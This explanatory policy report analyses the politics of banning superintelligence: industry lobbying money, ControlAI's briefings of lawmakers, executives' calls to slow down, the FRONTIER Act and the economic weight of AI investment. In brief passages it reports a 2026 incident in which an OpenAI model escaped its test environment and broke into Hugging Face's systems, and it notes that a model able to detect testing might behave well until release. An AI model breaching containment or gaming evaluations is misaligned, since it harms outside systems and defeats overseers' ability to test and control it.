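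Their figures do not fully support that conclusion. The count includes every lobbyist who mentioned AI in a filing, including those working for hospitals, retailers, unions and advocacy groups. Congress also passed no major AI regulation from 2020 to 2022, when AI lobbying was flat. Companies may have hired lobbyists after 2022 because regulation had become a real possibility. If so, the figures reflect how much companies feared regulation and can't show whether lobbying stopped it.

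The Campaign Legal Center's case study *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, published on 29 September 2026, argues that a tiny group of donors is drowning out the public and copying the cryptocurrency industry. Its total of more than $180 million combines money linked to OpenAI with money linked to Anthropic, although much of it went to groups with opposing aims. The total therefore measures how much AI companies and their leaders give to politics, but overstates how much they give to prevent regulation.

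Criticizing AI money does not commit either organization to supporting a ban on superintelligence. The Campaign Legal Center wants to change how Americans pay for elections and says that AI could bring public benefits as well as serious harm. For AI, Tanglis and O'Grady recommend enforceable rules for each sector, better-equipped regulators and protection for workers and children. Public Citizen has since gone further, joining a lawsuit in November that seeks to halt development of the most advanced models.

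### What the view predicts

If money is the main obstacle, removing it should change what Congress does. The structural view makes different predictions.

| Event | If political money is the main obstacle | If dependence on investment is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Congress limits political spending | Strict AI laws become more likely | Little changes |
| Candidates the industry supports lose badly | Legislators become bolder | Little changes |
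| AI investment collapses for unrelated reasons | Little changes while companies can still fund campaigns | Officials have less to protect |

Britain is a difficult case for the view that money is the main obstacle. It limits what parties and candidates can spend on elections and prohibits political advertising on television, yet its government declined to support Alex Sobel's bill. Companies can still lobby ministers and may influence policy that way instead, but campaign money cannot be the only obstacle to a ban.

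The new Congress will test this view in the United States from January 2027, when legislators will know how the industry's candidates fared. Some new members already favor strict measures. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has backed proposals similar to Sanders's, according to Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*. A ban could still fail because of the filibuster or Donald Trump's veto, but that would not show that money had little influence. Hearings, new sponsors and committee votes would be better evidence, particularly on rules that cost little and don't threaten investment. If those rules also stall in committees that Democrats control, the industry's critics will have to show that legislators still fear its money after an election that went against the industry.

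## The view that lawmakers will act once they believe the danger

Some advocates of a ban regard money as a secondary obstacle. They think most legislators have never seriously considered that superintelligence might kill everyone, and that those who came to believe it would vote for a ban even if it hurt investment or their own campaigns.

### The shared-danger argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the best-known case for this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system do what its makers intend, and that one built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth.

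If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, investors in superintelligence would die along with everyone else. Investors who oppose a ban would then be misjudging their own interests, and argument might change their minds.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to governments in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It. North Korea broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders know they would not survive the war. They argue that leaders who understood the danger of superintelligence would likewise want a treaty and help enforce it. If a few leaders did not, an alliance of major powers could deter them, using military force as a last resort. A treaty would therefore need the leaders of the most powerful countries, but not every country, to believe the danger.

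They concede that the argument weakens if the danger looks small. A leader who saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to go ahead. Suppose, for example, that an investor values the prize at a tenth of what survival is worth to them. At a 5% risk of death, the expected gain (0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095) exceeds the expected loss (0.05 × 1 = 0.05), but at 10% the loss is larger. The two are equal when the risk is one in eleven, or about 9%. For someone who values the prize at only a hundredth of survival, they are equal at about 1%.

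People can therefore favor a ban without being certain of doom, but the more they stand to gain from superintelligence, the more convinced of the danger they must be to give it up. This means that money and belief are not entirely separate obstacles.

### Whether governments can stop a technology

Many people who accept that superintelligence is dangerous think nobody can stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply on If Anyone Builds It that governments restrict technologies all the time. Private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful cheap energy would be, and every American state requires hair stylists to pass a licensing exam. Yudkowsky and Soares think many such rules, including those on new drugs and housing, go too far, but they would find it absurd for governments to hold back medicine and housing and not a technology that would kill everyone.

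The examples show that governments can restrict a technology, but some are weak evidence of whether they would do so against a rich industry's wishes. Licensing protects established hair stylists from competition, so George Stigler would have expected them to welcome it. Uranium is a better precedent, though governments that restrict private enrichment often carry it out themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider the objection that nuclear power frightens people because atomic bombs destroyed cities, whereas AI reminds them of helpful chatbots. They accept the contrast and say that people might not stop the threat if they never grasp it, so they see the lack of understanding as the obstacle.

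### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, which drafted Alex Sobel's bill, has built its campaign on the idea that lawmakers will act once they believe the danger. Its leaders explain their reasoning in a plan addressed partly to donors, *Preventing extinction from ASI [artificial superintelligence] on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour). They write that "awareness is the bottleneck" and that a single honest conversation is often enough to win a politician's support. They expect little conflict between interest groups because "approximately no one wants to die from ASI".

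In this method, staff write to legislators they do not know, explain the risk of extinction in plain terms, and ask each one to support a short public statement. They then ask supporters to speak publicly and back legislation, and they count how many people take each step. García Martínez, who runs the briefings in Britain, describes her experience there in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Parliamentary staff and MPs warned her early on that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find. After 40 or 50 had signed, they began introducing colleagues, and later recruits found it easier to join people they trusted.

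By August 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, up from 279 in March, according to its *Superintelligent AI* and *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). More than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers supported its campaigns. The American effort is smaller. Miotti and his co-authors reported meetings with 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices, which often means speaking to staff. ControlAI also reports helping people send over 195,000 messages to elected officials.

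Supporters have agreed to quite different things:

| Action | Number | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| UK campaign statement, by May 2026 | 125 lawmakers, 93 of them MPs or peers | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI |
| Amendment to the UK cyber security bill, March 2026 | 11 MPs as co-sponsors | Emergency powers to shut down data centers and AI systems |
| Letter to Andy Burnham, September 2026 | More than 70 MPs and peers | Sobel's ban and an international agreement |
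| Canadian campaign statement, by August 2026 | More than 30 lawmakers | Negotiating an international prohibition |

The British statement describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security but does not call for a ban. It calls on the government to keep Labour's manifesto promise to regulate, so a Labour MP could sign it without departing from party policy. The Canadian statement goes further. Its signatories want Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" system to prohibit superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*.

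The September letter is better evidence that belief in the danger leads to support for a ban. Stan reports that its signatories include Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and politicians from several parties. If most of them had already signed the statement, a large share of ControlAI's Westminster supporters moved from supporting regulation to supporting a ban within months. But a politician risks much less by signing a letter than by defying the party leadership in a vote.

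*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza), the most detailed assessment by people outside ControlAI's staff, found that about 48.5% of politicians who were not yet supporters signed after a meeting. Its two authors disclose that they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, so the assessment is not independent. The result is impressive for a small organization that started without contacts, but politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more receptive than those who ignore the email.

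The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, against 45 for Zero Hour, which asks politicians to back a climate and nature bill. The most encouraging precedent is Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, launched in 2005. It persuaded 412 MPs to sign a motion for a climate law, and Parliament passed the law three and a half years after the launch. But most politicians already accepted that climate change was real, and some 200,000 people had written to their MPs. In May 2026, only about 7% of the House of Commons supported ControlAI.

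ControlAI has also had little access to ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Critics of the industry would take this as evidence of its lobbying power, but ControlAI could equally say that ministers have not acted because they have hardly heard the case.

### A former defense secretary's case

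Des Browne, Britain's defense secretary from 2006 to 2008, is the kind of convert the campaign hopes for. In June 2026 he argued for a ban in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a guest commentary for RUSI, a defense think tank that does not necessarily share his views. He recalls that before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations showed this was extraordinarily unlikely. Leading AI scientists can offer no such reassurance and are warning of the opposite.

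Browne thinks Britain should ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a worldwide ban. He argues that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty.

The nuclear comparison partly counts against Browne. Governments understood well what atomic bombs could do, and several built them anyway. Browne answers that people control bombs, whereas a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. His case therefore depends on governments accepting that they could not control superintelligence, because a government that thought it merely powerful and dangerous might want it more.

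### Believing the danger and still not acting

The chief executives of leading AI companies are the hardest case for the shared-danger argument. In 2023 they signed a Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They knew the argument better than almost any legislator does, but they kept developing AI. Miotti and colleagues believe that only an extreme minority would knowingly gamble with extinction, but even a small minority can continue development if it runs the companies.

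The executives could also be trapped in a race that none of them can leave on their own. Their September 2026 call for a slowdown fits that explanation. But a slowdown is much milder than a ban, and some executives may believe they can manage the risk.

In a House of Lords exchange in January 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a minister accepted that advanced AI carries risks but said people still debate what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it. She relied on existing regulators and the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests AI models, and would not commit to legislation. More briefings might change her mind about the danger, but they would also have to convince her that the institute could not contain it.

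Other politicians want both protection and a share of the industry. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads ControlAI's effort in Parliament, told Ahmed for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) that success would mean recognizing superintelligence as a security threat and "serious and significant investment" in British AI. The two aims are compatible if the investment goes into narrower systems, but could conflict once British companies wanted to compete at the frontier.

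*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a press report on the website of the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a similar mixture among American legislators at a House roundtable in April 2026. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, had no faith that Congress would adopt even common-sense safeguards. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies. Crane's question is well short of a firm belief in the danger, so advocates can fairly say that nobody has yet tested what Congress would do if it were convinced.

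Politicians may also wait for someone else to act first. A reader of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, ControlAI's plan as posted on the forum LessWrong, called an international ban "US-led or bust" and doubted that British or Canadian leadership would impress Washington. ControlAI's representatives replied that smaller countries could build public support and start negotiations that the United States would later take over.

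One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez's briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The politician could leave fully aware of the danger and still not know how to help. García Martínez now brings up practical steps earlier in each meeting.

Miotti and his co-authors acknowledge that a ban would slow general-purpose AI and mean giving up economic and military advantages, and that officials would feel pressure to settle for half-measures. They think officials could resist that pressure only if understanding of extinction risk were widespread and specific. Building that understanding would take much more than one honest conversation with each legislator. They put their chance of securing an international ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and 30% even with $500 million.

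### Skeptics who know the argument

ControlAI's strategy works best on people who have never heard the argument. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches about AI's social and economic effects at Stanford, has heard it and rejects it. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a July 2026 reply to an article by Andrea Miotti, he disputes three of its premises:

- **Measurement.** Kaplan regards intelligence as a loose collection of abilities, so he thinks it makes little sense to ask whether a machine has more of it than a person. Sobel's bill avoids this problem by asking whether a system could defeat or evade the authorities.
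- **Runaway improvement.** Every process reaches a limit, he argues, just as no browser can fetch a page before the user requests it. Even so, the limit for AI could lie far above human ability.
- **Independent goals.** Kaplan says AI systems do only what people tell them to do. Advocates can answer that a system could do great harm while pursuing a goal that a person gave it.

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and the two sides drew opposite lessons from it. Berger called for urgent action. Kaplan pointed out that OpenAI had disabled safeguards and told the model to attempt advanced attacks, and that the model finished the task and reported its results without pursuing aims of its own. If an incident like this leaves each side more confident, further incidents may not lead them to agree.

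Kaplan supports regulating AI but considers a ban unworkable, because no test separates superintelligence from other advanced AI and data centers have many uses. Someone could accept the danger and still share the second concern. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), for instance, objects that AI already in use has traits the Sanders–Casar bill would ban. Redrafting the bill might satisfy that critic but would not satisfy Kaplan.

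ControlAI finds that most people readily see the danger of building something powerful that nobody understands, so advocates do not need to convince every expert. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning. But legislators also hear from skeptics such as Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank. He told members at the House roundtable that he did not think AI would kill us, though he wanted the government to fund safety research.

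Companies can also spend money on spreading doubt. ControlAI expects this to be the industry's main tactic but thinks it will work poorly because the danger threatens everyone. If it works well, the industry's money will cause some of the disbelief, and advocates will have to overcome both.

A reader of the plan on the Alignment Forum objected that it treats a conflict over what people want as a misunderstanding. Some people may understand the danger and still prefer to take the risk, and explaining it to them again will not help.

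### Separating a shortage of belief from a shortage of will

ControlAI could test its theory that lawmakers will act once they believe the danger. It estimates that with $50 million a year it could brief every member of Congress within three to six months. If it briefed them in random order, researchers could compare members who had been briefed with those still waiting. They would need to count politically risky actions, such as sponsoring a ban, and ask members confidentially before and after each briefing how likely they thought extinction was.

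If both the estimates and sponsorship rose, ignorance was holding members back. If only the estimates rose, members lacked the will to act or thought a ban was the wrong remedy. If the estimates barely moved, members had heard the argument and remained unconvinced, as Kaplan did. ControlAI's published conversion rate cannot distinguish these cases because it does not show why about half of the politicians the group briefed declined to sign.

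Fifteen former ministers signed the September letter, and Browne published his commentary as he was retiring from the House of Lords. Former ministers are freer to say what they think, because serving ones have to support government policy in public. Another test is therefore what ControlAI's supporters do if they enter government. If they press for a ban from inside it, that would be strong evidence that belief can overcome the pressures of office, but if they fall silent once they are responsible for growth and investment, the obstacle is something other than disbelief.

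## The view that advocates should seek limits the companies could accept

Some people who take the danger of superintelligence seriously think a ban is the wrong thing to demand now. They would rather campaign for compulsory testing, licensing, or a slowdown until safety research catches up. Leading companies say they want something similar, and Donald Trump might sign it into law.

Limits the companies could accept have a better chance in Congress than a ban does. The day after the November elections, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. On those numbers, a bill that Trump was willing to sign would need four Republican senators to end debate and no Republicans in the House. If he vetoed a ban, overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives,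 even if every Democrat voted for it. Supporters of a ban could wait for a new president in 2029, but until then companies would keep building more capable models with no federal law requiring them to test anything. Testing rules also threaten investment less than a ban would, because a company whose model passes can still sell it.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI did not endorse the Sanders–Casar bill, but he is not simply asking for less. Three weeks before the sponsors released its text, he called on Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal on AI, according to Roll Call. Such a deal may be harder to get than an American statute.

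Safety advocates also disagree about what to ask of the companies. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes a debate over whether to convince developers to stop advancing AI's capabilities or to make sure that the developers considered most responsible are in the lead. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio leaned toward the first strategy in October, when he urged workers who prioritize safety to leave frontier companies. Supporters of the second strategy want a careful company to win the race, which a ban would end. Testing rules would let the race continue, and could even help the careful company if its rivals had to spend more than it did to comply.

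### What company leaders asked for in September 2026

On 9 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. He also described its efforts to establish international standards, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That same week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

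The best-known appeal came on 12 September from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He wrote that progress "will still seem fast". He did not want companies to stop, arguing that refusing to build AI would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Amodei also asked for independent auditors to check the companies and for global cooperation on rules.

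Other leaders answered within hours:

- **Sam Altman** of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier."
- **Elon Musk** of xAI wrote, "Dario is right." The three words, quoted by Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, leave it unclear whether he endorsed the auditors and the global rules or only the slowdown.
- **Demis Hassabis**, the chair of Google DeepMind, agreed on the need for a slower pace.

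Under Amodei's condition, companies may advance capabilities only as fast as risk prevention can keep up. There is no agreed way to measure the speed of either, so all four men could accept the condition and still disagree about when it required them to slow down.

In November Amodei proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken toward them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also explained that he prefers rules to abstention because he thinks developers and governments can change the chance of disaster, so it is a mistake to picture AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds.

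Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives produce a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasts of a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that kept every company in its present position would suit Anthropic. Casar has a similar complaint about voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk. That "is not how this works in any other industry", he told reporters.

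Anthropic would also have to slow down a lot. According to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), the evaluation group METR estimated in early November that the pace of AI improvements at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own research. Most of that year came before Amodei's essay, so the estimate is weak evidence about whether he has kept his word.

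### Why a company may want a limit it would not adopt alone

Two hypothetical companies, equally strong, must each decide whether to race or slow down. The invented figures below show what each outcome is worth to one company's owners, in billions of dollars. The cost of danger is what the owners would pay to remove the risk to themselves.

| Outcome | Profit | Cost of danger | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
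| Both companies race | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Both slow down | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| This company races, its rival slows down | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| This company slows down, its rival races | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| A ban stops both | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Each company earns more by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival slows down, racing earns $60 billion instead of $35 billion, and if the rival races, it earns $20 billion instead of losing $10 billion. Both therefore race and earn $20 billion each, although they would earn $35 billion each if both slowed down. With a $40 billion fine for racing, a company that raced would earn only $20 billion against a slow rival and lose $20 billion against one that raced. Both would then slow down and earn $35 billion each, so a law restricting them would leave both better off.

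These owners would welcome a compulsory slowdown but fight a ban, because a ban is worth 15 to them and racing is worth 20. Owners who feared superintelligence more might subtract 60 for the danger of a full race, which would make racing worth −10, the worst of the three options. A slowdown that reduced this deduction to 10 would be worth 30, more than the ban, but if it reduced the deduction only to 30, it would be worth 10 and they should prefer the ban.

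Much of the dispute between incrementalists and supporters of a ban is about that last comparison. Amodei believes careful development can remove a large part of the danger, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe it would remove almost none with anything like current methods.

Companies could try to agree on such limits without a law, but they find it hard to agree even when the stakes are low. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. But an American law would not bind a Chinese rival, which is one reason the executives' appeals mention international rules.

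### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the bill in Congress closest to what the executives requested. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan's *US HB9925*, 2026). It puts heavier duties on larger developers, and those in higher tiers must also meet the requirements of the tiers below. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes the tiers as follows.

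| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; undergo a yearly independent audit; register with the government |
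| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed evaluator and give it access to unredacted records at any time |

A violation would cost up to $1 million a day, so a company that ignored one requirement for a year could owe $365 million. That is about 11% of the minimum a top-tier company spends on AI development in a year. A fine that small would not stop the race between the two companies in the example.

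The government would license the evaluators, but developers would not need its permission to train or release a model. The evaluators would judge whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a developer who counted that as a benefit could justify a considerable chance of disaster under this standard.

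The bill comes closest to a ban in its emergency powers. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, its release or its use inside the company. "Catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident such as a model escaping its developer's control. The procedure has several steps:

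1. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk has to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days.
3. The company can demand a hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order.
4. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it any number of times, each time on a new finding of imminent risk.

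Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. An order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the secretary decided otherwise. A determined secretary could keep one dangerous project stopped for years. But the secretary would first have to notice the project and show that the danger was present or impending, whereas a ban would make the work illegal from the start.

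### Preemption and the chances of a stronger bill

In return for these duties, the industry would get relief from state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. Its sponsors aimed this clause at laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases. The part on audits also covers any requirement that a developer obtain approval before training or releasing a model, so it would probably prevent a state from trying to limit catastrophic risk by licensing frontier developers. Because the clause does not mention outright prohibitions, a state ban on superintelligence might survive, though courts would have to decide.

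The introduced bill would block state laws with no end date. An earlier version would have blocked them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained at the time that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

The FRONTIER Act appeals to the industry because it would preempt state laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) explains that the super PAC network Leading the Future wants one federal law to override state AI laws. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that many Democrats consider the act a nonstarter because of preemption, and that party leaders resented Trahan for going over their heads. Maria Cantwell, in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework that calls for "constant oversight" of frontier models and does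 not discuss preemption. Adam Thierer, who favors preemption, replied that there would be no compromise without it.

In *The Flood*, Leicht partly blames the difficulty on the safety movement's choice of allies. Child safety groups, labor unions and populists helped the movement block laws that favored the industry, but most of them would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow safety rules. Leicht suspects that the bill had fewer cosponsors as a result, but doubts that it ever had much chance.

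Hashim thinks the elections changed the bargain. He expects Congress to pass a stronger bill in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. He reasons that Democrats need few Republican votes, that Republicans will be more willing to defy Trump after a heavy defeat, and that legislators will be less afraid of the industry's super PACs. He also predicts that companies will soften their opposition because they expect a Democratic president after 2028, and that this softening might persuade Trump to sign.

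The forecast depends heavily on Trump, as Hashim admits, and on Democrats staying united. Two days later, he and his colleagues at the newsletter Transformer warned that the new majority would probably split because many different kinds of Democrats had won.

Trahan is already rewriting her bill, which would otherwise lapse in January. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) calls the original requirements "table stakes". Her new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest laboratories and require companies to report near misses. It would also let the government pause a model whenever its developer failed to reduce catastrophic risk adequately, which seems much easier to prove than an imminent catastrophe.

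### Whether partial rules lead to a ban or replace it

Supporters of a ban answer that these limits would not stop superintelligence. A company could publish its plans, pass its audits, report every incident and still build the system. Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders make their products more advanced if they admit they are losing control. Testing helps only if someone can recognize the dangerous model in time, and a model that could detect testing might behave well until its release.

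Partial rules can also use up the political attention that a ban needs. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This removed most of the fallout that had frightened the public, and the protests faded. The three governments kept testing underground for nearly thirty years, and the comprehensive ban campaigners wanted has still not come into force. Members of Congress who passed an AI safety law could likewise tell voters that they had dealt with the problem.

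Asking for a ban does not necessarily hurt the chances of milder rules. The FRONTIER Act, with its audits and emergency orders, looks moderate beside Sanders and Casar's bill, under which executives could face 20 years in prison. Trahan recalls that the FRONTIER Act once felt like the best her side could hope for, though the election probably did more to change her expectations than Sanders and Casar did.

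Incrementalists can cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs, the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, already supported international limits. In 1990 governments tightened the agreement into a complete phase-out, using the meetings and reporting system that the first version had created. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and a company that has staked its future on superintelligence may have nothing comparable to sell.

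The same could happen with AI. Whoever enforces a ban has to know which companies are training large models, have experts who can assess those models, and be able to order a halt. The FRONTIER Act would create a register of large developers, a body of licensed evaluators and a tested legal procedure for suspending development. Congress could later add a ban and assign it to officials with years of related experience, instead of waiting for Sanders and Casar's new department to hire staff.

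Two provisions of the introduced bill would make it harder to ban superintelligence. Officials could raise the computing threshold above 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so a developer who used better methods to build a dangerous system with less computing power could fall outside the law. The emergency procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president who wanted to halt superintelligence on that ground could not use other emergency powers and would need a separate order for each developer, renewed every 90 days.

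## How much economic activity a ban would put at risk

The sums that companies announce for AI investment are a poor guide to how much economic activity a ban would put at risk. They are several times larger than what the investment adds to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, and much of the money pays for computing that a ban could leave legal. They therefore give little support to the argument that no government will give up AI investment, which assumes that the economy would lose a great deal if the investment stopped and that a ban would stop most of it.

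### What the largest companies spend

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together increased their capital expenditure from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would for the first time be more than the cash their operations bring in.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the quarterly spending figures that the four largest spenders report to investors. The four spent over $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Since January, most of them have also raised their planned spending for the year.

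| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The companies have not yet given spending figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' spending will probably reach a trillion dollars unless the industry slows down.

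These totals cover the whole world and include things other than AI. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud computing business and the rest went to other parts of the company, including its shops and warehouses.

### From spending to GDP

GDP measures domestic production, so statisticians subtract imports when they calculate it. When a company installs a $1 million server made abroad, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, and GDP does not change. The building that houses the server adds to GDP because American workers built it.

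Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, has estimated how much difference this makes. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centers and the equipment inside them at roughly $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. He assumes that about 90% of the computers, 80% of the communications equipment and 10% of the construction come from abroad. For the increase in spending since the boom began, that works out at 75% imported and 25% domestic. Applying the same shares to all the spending gives:

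- $840 billion × 0.25 = $210 billion of domestic production
- $210 billion ÷ $33.6 trillion of GDP = 0.6%

The economy usually grows by that much in about four months. Companies were also building data centers before the boom and would presumably keep building some without it. Spending above the 2015 to 2022 trend is 1.3% of GDP, and a quarter of that is about 0.3%. Furman gets the same result from a fuller simulation using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, in which the buildout has raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage points.

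The import share is the weakest number in the calculation. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that equipment makes up two-thirds of the cost of a large AI campus, and buildings and power make up the other third. If 10% of the equipment and 90% of the buildings and power were domestic, the domestic share would be 37%, and the whole buildout would account for 0.9% of GDP instead of 0.6%. Furman suspects that the calculation's import share is too low, because trade data suggest that imports could supply more than 75%.

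Lobbyists sometimes count investment as GDP without subtracting imports. *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (June 2026), a paper against chip tariffs from the technology trade association CCIA, treats $90 billion a year of lost capital expenditure as $90 billion of lost GDP. Subtracting imports at Furman's share would bring the direct loss closer to $23 billion.

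Other activity would also replace some of the remaining domestic production. Furman points out that the boom arrived when the economy was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment. Extra demand then pushes up interest rates, which discourages other investment, particularly in housing. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell by 13%, and spending on factories fell by 22%.

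The AI boom did not necessarily cause all of that decline. But if data center work ended, some electricians and builders could move to projects that high interest rates or a shortage of workers had delayed. They could not all move at once, so a sudden stop would cost more than a gradual one.

### Shares of growth and shares of GDP

AI's contribution to the American economy is sometimes given as half or more of economic growth and sometimes as 0.3% of GDP. These figures differ mostly because the first is a share of the increase in GDP, while the second is a share of total GDP.

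Suppose an economy produces $100 one year, including $2 of AI investment, and $102 the next, including $3. AI investment accounted for half the growth but only about 3% of the economy. If it had stayed at $2, growth would have been 1% instead of 2%. If it had vanished and nothing had replaced it, the economy would have shrunk to $99. Either would hurt, but both losses are far smaller than half the economy.

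People confuse the two. Liberty Nation (2026), a political website, gave AI capital expenditure's "share of the economy" as "at least half". The actual share is about 2.5%, and subtracting imports would lower it.

The most quoted growth figure comes from Furman, who calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, which makes up only 4% of GDP, supplied 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported the calculation along with Furman's warning that, without the boom, other sectors might have made up about half of the lost growth. The trade association's paper cites the 92% figure without that warning.

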